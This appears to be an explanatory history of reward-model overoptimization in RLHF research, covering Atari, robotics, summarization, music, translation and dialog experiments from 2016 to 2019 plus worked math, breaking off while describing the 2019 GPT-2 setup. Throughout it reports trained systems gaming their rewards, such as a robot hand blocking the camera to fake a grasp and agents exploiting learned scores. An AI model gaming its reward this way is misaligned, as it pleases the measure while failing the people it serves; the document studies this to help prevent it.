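# How reward-model overoptimization was discovered in RLHF research

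## Learned rewards and what it means to over-optimize them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on what people prefer. Paid raters, called labelers, compare outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any output, and training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score well. Reward-model overoptimization occurs when, past some point in this training, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse.

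In 2020, researchers at OpenAI were training models to summarize Reddit posts, including one by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics and asked whether he was too old to start. One model produced a readable summary. Another, which the researchers had optimized much more heavily against a reward model, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continued with a string of question marks and ended in an obscene plea for change. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a short account for general readers, prints both summaries. The full paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), includes more output from the over-optimized model, and its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent use nearly the same misspelt phrases. The researchers had over-optimized this model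 deliberately, to find out how far they could go. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization, but further optimization made them like the summaries less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

Either researchers watching their own training runs or people using a finished product could have seen this failure first. Which group did depends on what counts as the failure, and that depends on how the training works.

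### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a model that can already do the task passably, usually because it has learned from human-written examples. This model is called the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Labelers then see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than grading each output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labelers used the scale differently from one another and that their scores drifted as the model changed.

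The reward model r takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y1 to y2, training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The term inside the logarithm is the reward model's predicted probability that the labeler picks y1. If the two outputs have equal scores, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. (Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four outputs and used the matching four-way loss.)

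The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A high score is a prediction that labelers would prefer this output to others. The prediction is based on the comparisons they made, which cover a small and rather narrow set of outputs.

### Optimizing against the score

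During reinforcement learning, the policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the OpenAI experiments) raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that extracts all the possible reward from its environment. Some of that reward may come from the reward model's mistakes.

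Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the device over from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, trained on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π is the policy in training and ρ the initial policy. An output that has become e times (about 2.7 times) likelier than it was at the start loses β points. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved, and β is the price of each nat. The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still valid.

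This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive. Take the distribution

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The average penalized reward of any policy π equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, the best policy is π* itself. In short, the optimum is π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β).

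Under the formula, if one output outscores another by Δ points, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δ/β), and halving β squares that factor. The factor is the same whether the Δ points came from quality or from an error in the reward model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this operation exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. Training runs may stop well short of the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they tested their method on a known reward function.

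Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of pressure with no further training. The policy draws n outputs, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the top one. Researchers usually compute the resulting divergence from the initial policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression above can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score and writing each rank as a number u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the expression above, which grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached about 6 nats with n = 1,000 and needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10.

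Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The two agree closely when every output is improbable and n is small enough that the same output rarely appears twice, which is roughly true of long texts at moderate n. The same divergence also doesn't produce the same improvement under best-of-n and PPO. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

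### An invented example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. The initial policy gives a decent answer with probability 0.5, a useless one with probability 0.499 and a strange one with probability 0.001. Their true values are 1, 0 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the strange answer 3, perhaps because no labeler saw anything like it. These scores are the proxy reward, the quantity that training maximizes. I made up these numbers and used the formula for the optimum to calculate the rows below from them.

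| Policy | Probability of the strange answer | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 1.1% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.25 | 85.4% | 5.57 | 2.71 | −1.56 |

At first, optimization mostly moves probability from the useless answer to the decent one, and both columns on the right rise. True value peaks at about 0.73, near β = 0.7. Meanwhile, optimization multiplies the starting odds of the strange answer against the decent one by e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and almost 3,000 at β = 0.25. That last factor is large enough to favor the strange answer even though it started at odds of 500 to 1 against.

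Someone who watched only the proxy column would see the score improve in every row. Testing the reward model before training on samples from the initial policy would not have helped much, because the reward model is wrong on only one output in a thousand and the two averages differ by only 0.005 at that point.

Best-of-n sampling turns over in the same way. On these three outputs, true value climbs to about 0.97 at n = 8 and has fallen to about −0.90 by n = 1,000. (With so few outputs the usual formula is also badly off: at n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and the real divergence is 4.0.)

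This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned model so much that the true objective suffers. The definition has changed little since. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. By that standard, the policy at β = 0.5 is already overoptimized, although it is still better than the initial policy.

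Overoptimization is easy to confuse with two related problems. The first is ordinary error in the reward model. At β = 1 the proxy value is 0.76 and the true value is 0.70, so the reward model is imperfect, but the true value is still rising, so the policy is not yet over-optimized. The second is collapse. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Endless repetition alone is therefore not evidence of a bad reward model. "Reward hacking" is a looser term for getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and overoptimization of a reward model is one form of it.

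### Two gaps

The example treats true value as a known number. In practice, someone has to supply it, and a learned reward can go wrong at two points in that process.

The first gap is between the reward model and the labelers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other labelers preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When the improved version was shorter, labelers preferred it about 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The reward model favored length more than the labelers did, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting such a bias. More comparisons narrow this gap, but slowly. In the idealized model of Aouad and colleagues, the divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

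The second gap is between the labelers' judgments and what the designers wanted. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce this gap in full. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers that mostly copied sentences from the source text. Labelers rated them highly, but the researchers had wanted something else. They described a "mismatch" between the quality they meant to teach and what the labelers evaluated, and suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was quick.

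Having labelers rate the optimized policy's outputs can reveal the gap between their preferences and the reward model, because their ratings fall while the model's score rises. The gap between the labelers' preferences and the designers' goals requires a different check, because a policy that exploits the labelers' habits will still please them. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it.

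The gold reward is the score researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. Sometimes it comes from human raters, but Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model instead. A plot of gold reward against proxy reward measures how far the proxy reward model departs from the raters or model that supplied its labels. To find out whether those labels were worth following, somebody has to judge the outputs by another standard, whether a researcher reading samples or a customer using the product.

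### Laboratory and public discoveries

We call a discovery "laboratory" if developers or researchers saw the failure while training or testing a system, and "public" if users of a released product noticed it first. Laboratories here include university groups as well as companies.

The answer depends on the order in which people noticed the problem, which is not always the order in which they published. A company may see a failure in training long before it tells anyone, so a paper's date shows only the latest time by which its authors knew. People can also notice a failure without diagnosing it. A user who complains that a chatbot has started to flatter everyone has noticed the fault, even if only the developer can trace it to a reward signal.

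## Atari games and robots, 2017–2019: agents exploit a learned reward

A year before anyone trained a learned reward this way at scale, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described how one might fail. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they went through the ways an agent (a program that acts in some environment, such as a game) could collect reward without doing what its designers wanted. They argued that rewards for complicated tasks would have to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks would possibly have to learn. Researchers could already fool such networks with small, deliberate changes to an input, so a learned reward function might be open to hacking if it had "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". The strange answer's score of 3 in the invented example above is a value of that kind.

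They also pointed out that the system in training can search for anything that scores well, while the reward function is typically "a static object" that cannot respond. One defense they considered was to train the reward function ahead of time and then freeze it, so that the agent could not influence it. But the designers would then be unable to train it further, which might create other weaknesses.

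These were all arguments, illustrated mostly with a fictional cleaning robot. In one example, a robot rewarded for using up cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. Two of the authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then helped run the first experiments that supported the arguments. A third, John Schulman, later worked on the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues.

### Endless rallies in Pong

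Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without showing them the true reward. They covered the on-screen score in the games with a black patch. People, mostly contractors, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the one in which better things happened. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices with the logistic loss described above, but the model scored each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of those scores. They used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game and 700 for each robotics task, so people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

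In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed clips from an untrained agent, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as the agent learned. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, to give more weight to recent play.

To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model afterwards. They tested it with synthetic labels, where a program answered each query by checking which clip had earned more true reward. The Atari variant had 5,000 labels, nearly as many as the standard method, and still did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

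Christiano and colleagues blamed the change in the agent's experience as it learns. Early clips show only the situations an untrained agent gets into, so a reward model trained on them captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a player wins a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes their own. A beginner presumably misses most balls, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about winning shots. If the reward model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an agent that never misses gets the highest possible total, 0, whether it wins every point or none. It then has no incentive to win points.

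*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the same work, gave a slightly different account. Once feedback stops, the agent keeps exploring, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has had no feedback. It may overestimate them, and then assign a higher reward to hitting the ball back and forth than to winning a point.

On either account, the labels did not cause the rallies, since in the ablation they came directly from the game score. The rallies show a gap between the reward model and the judgments it learned from. It is less clear whether they count as overoptimization in the strict sense. An endless rally scores zero, which is better than losing, so the true score may have stopped rising without falling. Christiano and colleagues plotted the true reward for this variant but did not plot the predicted reward alongside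 it.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another kind of failure from the same project. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and human evaluators judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the object as a ball and reports that the human supervisors mistakenly gave the behavior high reward.

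In this case the reward model may have fully matched the comparisons, because people did prefer those clips. The error was that the labelers' judgments differed from what the designers wanted. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, whether they came early or late. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to estimate.

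Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 about rewards that rely on imperfect perception, using the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. In the case of the hand, it was the humans who misperceived what was happening. Someone on the project evidently noticed the illusion, since the team corrected it before publishing. OpenAI gave no figures for how often it occurred, so the case is rather weak evidence, though it illustrates the problem well.

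### New agents against a frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) contained the first plots of the learned reward diverging from the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games. Each agent first imitated an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play. Most runs again used synthetic labels.

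The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, as the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

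For comparison, agents in these three games had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points respectively when new labels arrived throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues show the frozen runs as bars and curves, and the curves of predicted against true reward come from a single run per game. The curves clearly show the score falling, but one run is little evidence of how far it would fall on average.

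A reward model that had just guided one agent to a good score could not do the same for a new agent, probably because the original training had corrected it only on behavior the first agent tried. When the first agent found a loophole, clips of the behavior appeared among the comparisons and were labeled as worse, and the reward model changed. The new agent played the game differently and found other loopholes, but the reward model was no longer being corrected.

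Some loopholes involved timing. Each label compared two clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and recorded only which clip had earned more in total. A reward model can fit such a label while assigning reward to the moments just before a point instead of the moment that earned it. Where the game allows it, an agent could stay in those moments, never earn the point, and keep collecting predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true reward less closely over short stretches than over long ones, and that this made it exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from imprecise reward timing.

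Checking how well the reward models fitted their comparisons would have given little warning. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss was fairly close to the lowest value the labels allowed. In Enduro, a driving game, the loss was more than four times that minimum, mainly because very similar clips differed by a point or so. The agent still learned to play Enduro well.

All three games that failed were ones the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. In two of them, rewards are so rare that a large share of the clip pairs were ties, so the reward model had fewer informative labels. Three games are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the reward model making its errors where comparisons were scarce.

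### What the game score made visible

The researchers could read the game score, which was hidden from the agents, at every step without human labeling, so they could plot it continuously alongside the learned reward. To make a comparable plot two years later, Stiennon and colleagues had to ask labelers to judge summaries at each strength of optimization.

Ibarz and colleagues also used the score to locate the fault. They listed four possible causes of a bad result: the reward model fails to fit the data, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, the labelers make mistakes, or the labelers want something other than a high score. Synthetic labels rule out the last two, and a rising predicted reward rules out a failure to maximize it. That leaves the reward model. It had fitted its comparisons reasonably well in these games, so its errors must have come mostly in situations those comparisons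 didn't cover.

Agents' game scores were clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong when human contractors supplied the labels than when the labels were synthetic. In Pong and Breakout the labelers gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Between 5 and 10 percent of the labels were also plain mistakes, which did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

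These cases are milder versions of the robot hand's failure, and they occurred even though fresh human labels arrived throughout training. That limits the conclusion Ibarz and colleagues drew, that online feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. They found persistent hacking only when they froze the feedback, which is good evidence that new labels correct a reward model when it departs from its labelers' judgments, but no evidence that they help when those judgments depart from the goal.

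Even when training continued to add new labels to correct the reward model, the true score in some runs fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

### Robots and their "delusions"

A physical robot has no built-in score. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) taught a robot arm at DeepMind to lift and stack blocks and to lift a cloth. A person watched a video of an attempt and, instead of comparing it with another, drew a curve showing how close the robot was to finishing the task at each moment. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to score the laboratory's whole archive of recordings, including those of other tasks. They then trained the policy entirely on the scored archive before running it on the robot.

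Cabi and colleagues report that in the early rounds, the policies often exploited "delusions", undesired behaviors to which the reward model gave high reward. They attributed these to reward models that had not yet seen enough of the possible situations, the same diagnosis as in the Atari papers. When a delusion appeared, someone sketched a few of the episodes that contained it, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. They typically repeated this two or three times for each task, until the reward model's predictions looked satisfactory.

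Stiennon and colleagues cite this work as an example of behavior like that of their own over-optimized summarizers, though the similarity is loose. Cabi and colleagues describe the delusions in a short passage, without counting them or plotting predicted against actual success. They were trying to build working robots rather than measure the failure. Their account shows that the problem also arose in ordinary development on real hardware, with a different kind of human feedback and a different learning algorithm.

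The robot experiments had no score that could expose the failure, so a human operator had to watch the robot and judge whether it had succeeded. By that measure, the final policies succeeded in 80 percent of lifting trials and 60 percent of stacking trials with the ordinary blocks. The repaired reward models were evidently good enough to train on, but the later rounds also had more data, so some of the improvement may not have come from correcting delusions.

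Few people knew about the problem yet. Ibarz and colleagues thank Serkan Cabi for comments on their paper, and Leike and Amodei co-wrote both Atari papers. None of these systems was a product, so nobody outside the laboratories could have noticed the problem first.

### Fresh labels and what they cost

The Atari and robotics researchers all settled on the same remedy of continuing to collect human judgments of the current policy's behavior. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reprints a plot from Ibarz and colleagues, adds that labels collected during training also keep the reward model accurate on the situations the agent is currently visiting. But it still calls reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of learning rewards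 from people.

Human feedback cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which was already more than the roughly $25 of computing for a day's training. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full schedule of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours per game.

Scheduling was harder because people had to be at work while the agent trained, and contractors labeled at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues attributed the irregular progress on one robotics task to a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule. In Ibarz and colleagues' human-labeled runs, new labels arrived only about every six hours, and the agent took more than a million steps in between.

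Cabi and colleagues tried the tightest version of the loop by having an annotator refine the reward model while a robot practiced plugging a USB key into a computer, a task with an industrial use. After 100 annotated demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the robot succeeded more than 80 percent of the time within eight hours. The process occupied a person for most of a working day, and the researchers list the human in the loop among the method's limitations.

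A person can judge an Atari clip in a few seconds, but longer and harder outputs take more time. The 2018 agenda warned that timely feedback could become prohibitively expensive unless the agent helped decide when it was needed. Researchers who applied the method to text soon had to choose between collecting labels during training and collecting them in large batches between rounds.

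## Text metrics and the origin of the KL penalty, 2016–2019

Researchers who trained systems to write text could often use a score computed by a program instead of paying for human judgments. For summaries the usual score was ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced. It measures how much the wording of a summary overlaps with that of one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

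Suppose the human summary is "the dog chased the cat" and a system writes "the cat chased the dog". Every word matches, so ROUGE-1 is 100 percent, while ROUGE-2 is 75 percent and ROUGE-L is 60 percent. Good news summarizers in 2017 scored about 40 percent on ROUGE-1, so these scores are very high even though the system reversed who chased whom.

### A summarizer trained on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a network at Salesforce on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained the network to predict the human-written summaries word by word, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the most likely word at each step. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than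 the other, and less probable if it scored lower.

They also trained a third model on a mixture of the two objectives. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written each one. Five workers rated each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
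| Then ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. The usual fault was a string of short, broken sentences toward the end. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps", followed by "In" and "And" as separate sentences. It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same report. Stray fragments presumably lower an overlap score only slightly, and some contain a matching word. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

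Paulus and colleagues concluded that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE by reinforcement learning can harm a model's quality. The paper's abstract is less clear on this, because it combines the headline score of 41.16, which came from the model trained on ROUGE alone, with the claim that people found the summaries better, which refers to the mixed model.

This is overoptimization of a proxy, although the proxy was a formula, not a learned reward model. The formula was a poor measure of summary quality, so more data would not have fixed it. The experiment compared finished models and did not track quality during training. The mixed model had a middling ROUGE score and the best ratings, which fits a curve where quality rises and then falls as ROUGE increases, but it was trained on a different objective and can't be treated as an earlier point on the same run.

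*A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) repeats the finding that optimizing ROUGE directly produced ungrammatical text with high scores, and gives it as a known reason for the mixed objective.

### Melodies and the first KL penalty

The mixed objective requires a human-written summary for every article. Six months earlier, researchers at Google had published another remedy that requires only a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They developed it while trying to improve computer-generated melodies.

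In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63 percent of its notes were in stretches where it repeated one note too often. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a counterpoint textbook. The reward was higher for melodies that stayed in key, began on the home note and resolved large leaps, and it dropped by 100 points each time a note repeated excessively.

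They knew that the rules were incomplete. With nothing else to maximize, a model might learn "a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards". So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and paid the model for choosing notes that the copy considered likely. The reward for playing note a after the melody so far, s, was

log p(a|s) + r(a, s)/c,

where p is the frozen network's probability, r is the reward from the rules, and c sets the balance between them. Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), Jaques's post about the project for general readers, describes the copy as a way to ensure that the model remembers what it learned from real songs.

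The researchers connected this reward to an older objective from control theory. With π as the model in training, the objective is to maximize

E[r]/c − KL(π‖p).

Multiplying through by c gives E[r] − c·KL(π‖p), the penalized objective that Ziegler and colleagues used for language models, with c in place of β. The divergence is the average of log π − log p. When it is subtracted, the log p term rewards notes that are common in real songs, and the −log π term rewards a policy that spreads probability over several notes. Jaques and colleagues tested one version with only the log p term and two with both. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had penalized divergence from the policy at the previous step or from a uniform distribution, whereas they penalized divergence from a network trained on human work.

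For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a model on the rules alone. The final version of the paper, retitled *Sequence Tutor* (2017), reports that the frozen network gave this model's notes an average log probability of −3.65. That is a probability of about 1 in 38, and the network had 38 events to choose from, so by the standard of real songs the model did about as well as picking notes at random. All three penalized versions stayed closer to the original, and in the two better ones excessive repetition almost vanished while compliance with most of the other rules improved.

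In a test with 192 ratings, listeners preferred melodies from all three penalized versions to those from the original network. The version with only the log p part did about as well as the better of the other two. The test left out the model trained on rules alone, so the evidence that plain reinforcement learning ruined the music is the low probability the frozen network gave that model's melodies. This shows that the melodies had become unlike real songs, but it doesn't show how bad they sounded.

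A second experiment in the same paper showed a limit of the KL penalty. The researchers applied the method to strings of characters that encode molecules, with a reward for valid, drug-like compounds that would be easy to make. They noticed that the model could exploit the reward by repeating the letter N or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, which earned an unrealistically high score on one chemical property, so they added penalties for both. The final model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average on a separate measure of drug-likeness, also part of the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon is common in real molecules, so the pretrained network assigned it a high probability, and a penalty for diverging from that network did little to discourage it.

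### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

In both of those projects, a program computed the reward from a fixed formula or set of rules. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to get the reward from eBay shoppers. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

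The ratings contained almost no usable information about translation quality. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.66. eBay had not told shoppers what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that some people were rating the product, its picture or their satisfaction with the purchase. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, so the task itself was part of the problem, since most titles are strings of keywords rather than sentences.

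Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the system's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, much like ROUGE. The original system scored 28.38. It scored 28.19 after training on the real ratings and the same after training on randomly shuffled ones.

In one of their methods, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a network to predict shoppers' star ratings, so that it could score translations no shopper had rated. This network was effectively a reward model. Training against it raised the predicted reward from 53.93 to 55.42, but BLEU stayed level at 28.41 and the amount of editing needed to match the human translation rose by more than 10%. They found that the network greatly overrated translations with major faults.

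A learned reward for text, trained on feedback from a public product, had gone up with no gain in quality. But the reward predictor was poor from the start, so this was mostly ordinary reward-model error. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with ratings it had not seen, against 0.87 when the researchers trained it on simulated feedback. The measure of quality was also a text metric. Although the feedback came from shoppers, it was the researchers who found the fault. They trained and tested the new systems offline on stored data, a setup they favored because it avoids the risk of showing users worse translations.

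Shoppers' behavior was more useful than their explicit feedback. In a second dataset, of about 164,000 searches, the researchers rewarded a translated title for containing the words that the shopper had typed before clicking on it. BLEU rose to 34.52, though most of that gain came from training on eBay's own translations. The share of search words that reappeared in the titles rose from 46 to 68 percent, five points more than the same kind of training achieved without this reward. The researchers again mixed in an ordinary supervised objective because, they wrote, the model would otherwise have learned to output only the search words.

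### Chatbots that asked a question every turn

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, also preferred learning from people's behavior to asking for explicit ratings, which they considered too burdensome to collect at scale. Over several months, people chatted with more than 40 chatbots on a website, and the researchers kept 14,232 exchanges. They computed a reward from signals such as the sentiment of the user's reply, its length, the length of the conversation and how often the user typed "ha".

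One component depended only on what the bot said. An utterance earned half a point for containing a question word and another half for containing a question mark, because good listeners ask questions. The researchers noted that a bot could easily exploit this.

Without a KL penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks) it could output, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, bots wrote recognizable English and became noticeably more cheerful and polite.

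The researchers tracked divergence from the pretrained chatbot, which grew quickly and continuously without the penalty. They also computed the same signals from new users' replies, and had 90 crowd workers chat with the bots and rate them on seven-point scales. For the same learning algorithm, the penalty raised average fluency from 2.36 to 3.24 and overall quality from 1.87 to 2.38. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but the penalized bots as a group had significantly higher total ratings than the rest.

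How much of the failure came from the reward is unclear. The bots learned from a fixed set of old conversations, using an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each possible next word and picks the word with the highest estimate. The estimates are noisy for words that the data hardly cover, so the highest one is often too high. Because the bot cannot try out its replies, it never discovers the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues had met the same problem with frozen reward models in Atari games. The penalty helps by keeping the bot close to replies that the data cover.

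The penalty could even make the question reward usable. A bot trained with the penalty on that reward alone came second in total ratings among eight single-reward bots, although the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

The KL penalty prevented a collapse, but the penalized bots did not get better quality ratings than the pretrained chatbot they had started from. They did draw more positive reactions from users, which they were rewarded for, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not fully cover what makes a good conversation.

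### The purpose of the penalty in 2019

By the middle of 2019, researchers expected the KL penalty to keep a model's language realistic and varied, and to steer it away from outputs whose value it could not estimate. Jaques and colleagues thought the penalty might be especially important for dialog because nobody can write down the true reward, and maximizing an imperfect one can make conversations worse.

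Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty that September, crediting both the music and the chatbot work. In some of their tasks, labelers judged only the style of a text, such as whether it was positive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This made the penalty part of the definition of the task, and their samples from a run without it show how much the task depended on it.

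Researchers still set the strength of the KL penalty largely by judgment. For the melodies, Jaques and colleagues tried several values of c and chose 0.5 because they liked how the results sounded. Gao and colleagues did not measure the penalty against a gold reward until 2022, when they found that it acted much like stopping training early.

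## GPT-2 trained on human preferences, 2019

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls planning to follow his work on Atari games with a version using language models, to be finished in the first half of 2018. He says his timeline was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Christiano, Ziegler and colleagues published that version in September 2019. Four of their results bear on overoptimization: the text their model wrote without a KL penalty, a summarizer that copied its source, a comparison of two ways to collect labels, and a bug. These results had different causes, and not all of them were faults in the reward model.

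The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. For two tasks, it continued a passage from a book for 24 tokens in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles in up to 75 tokens. Labelers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, chose the best of four outputs for each prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Five thousand choices were enough for each style, while the main summarizers used 60,000. Each policy then trained on 2 million of its own outputs, so on the style tasks the reward model scored 400 outputs for every human choice it had learned from.

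The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer. The researchers rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts GPT-2 wrote before training on human preferences, so one point of reward equaled one standard deviation of those scores.

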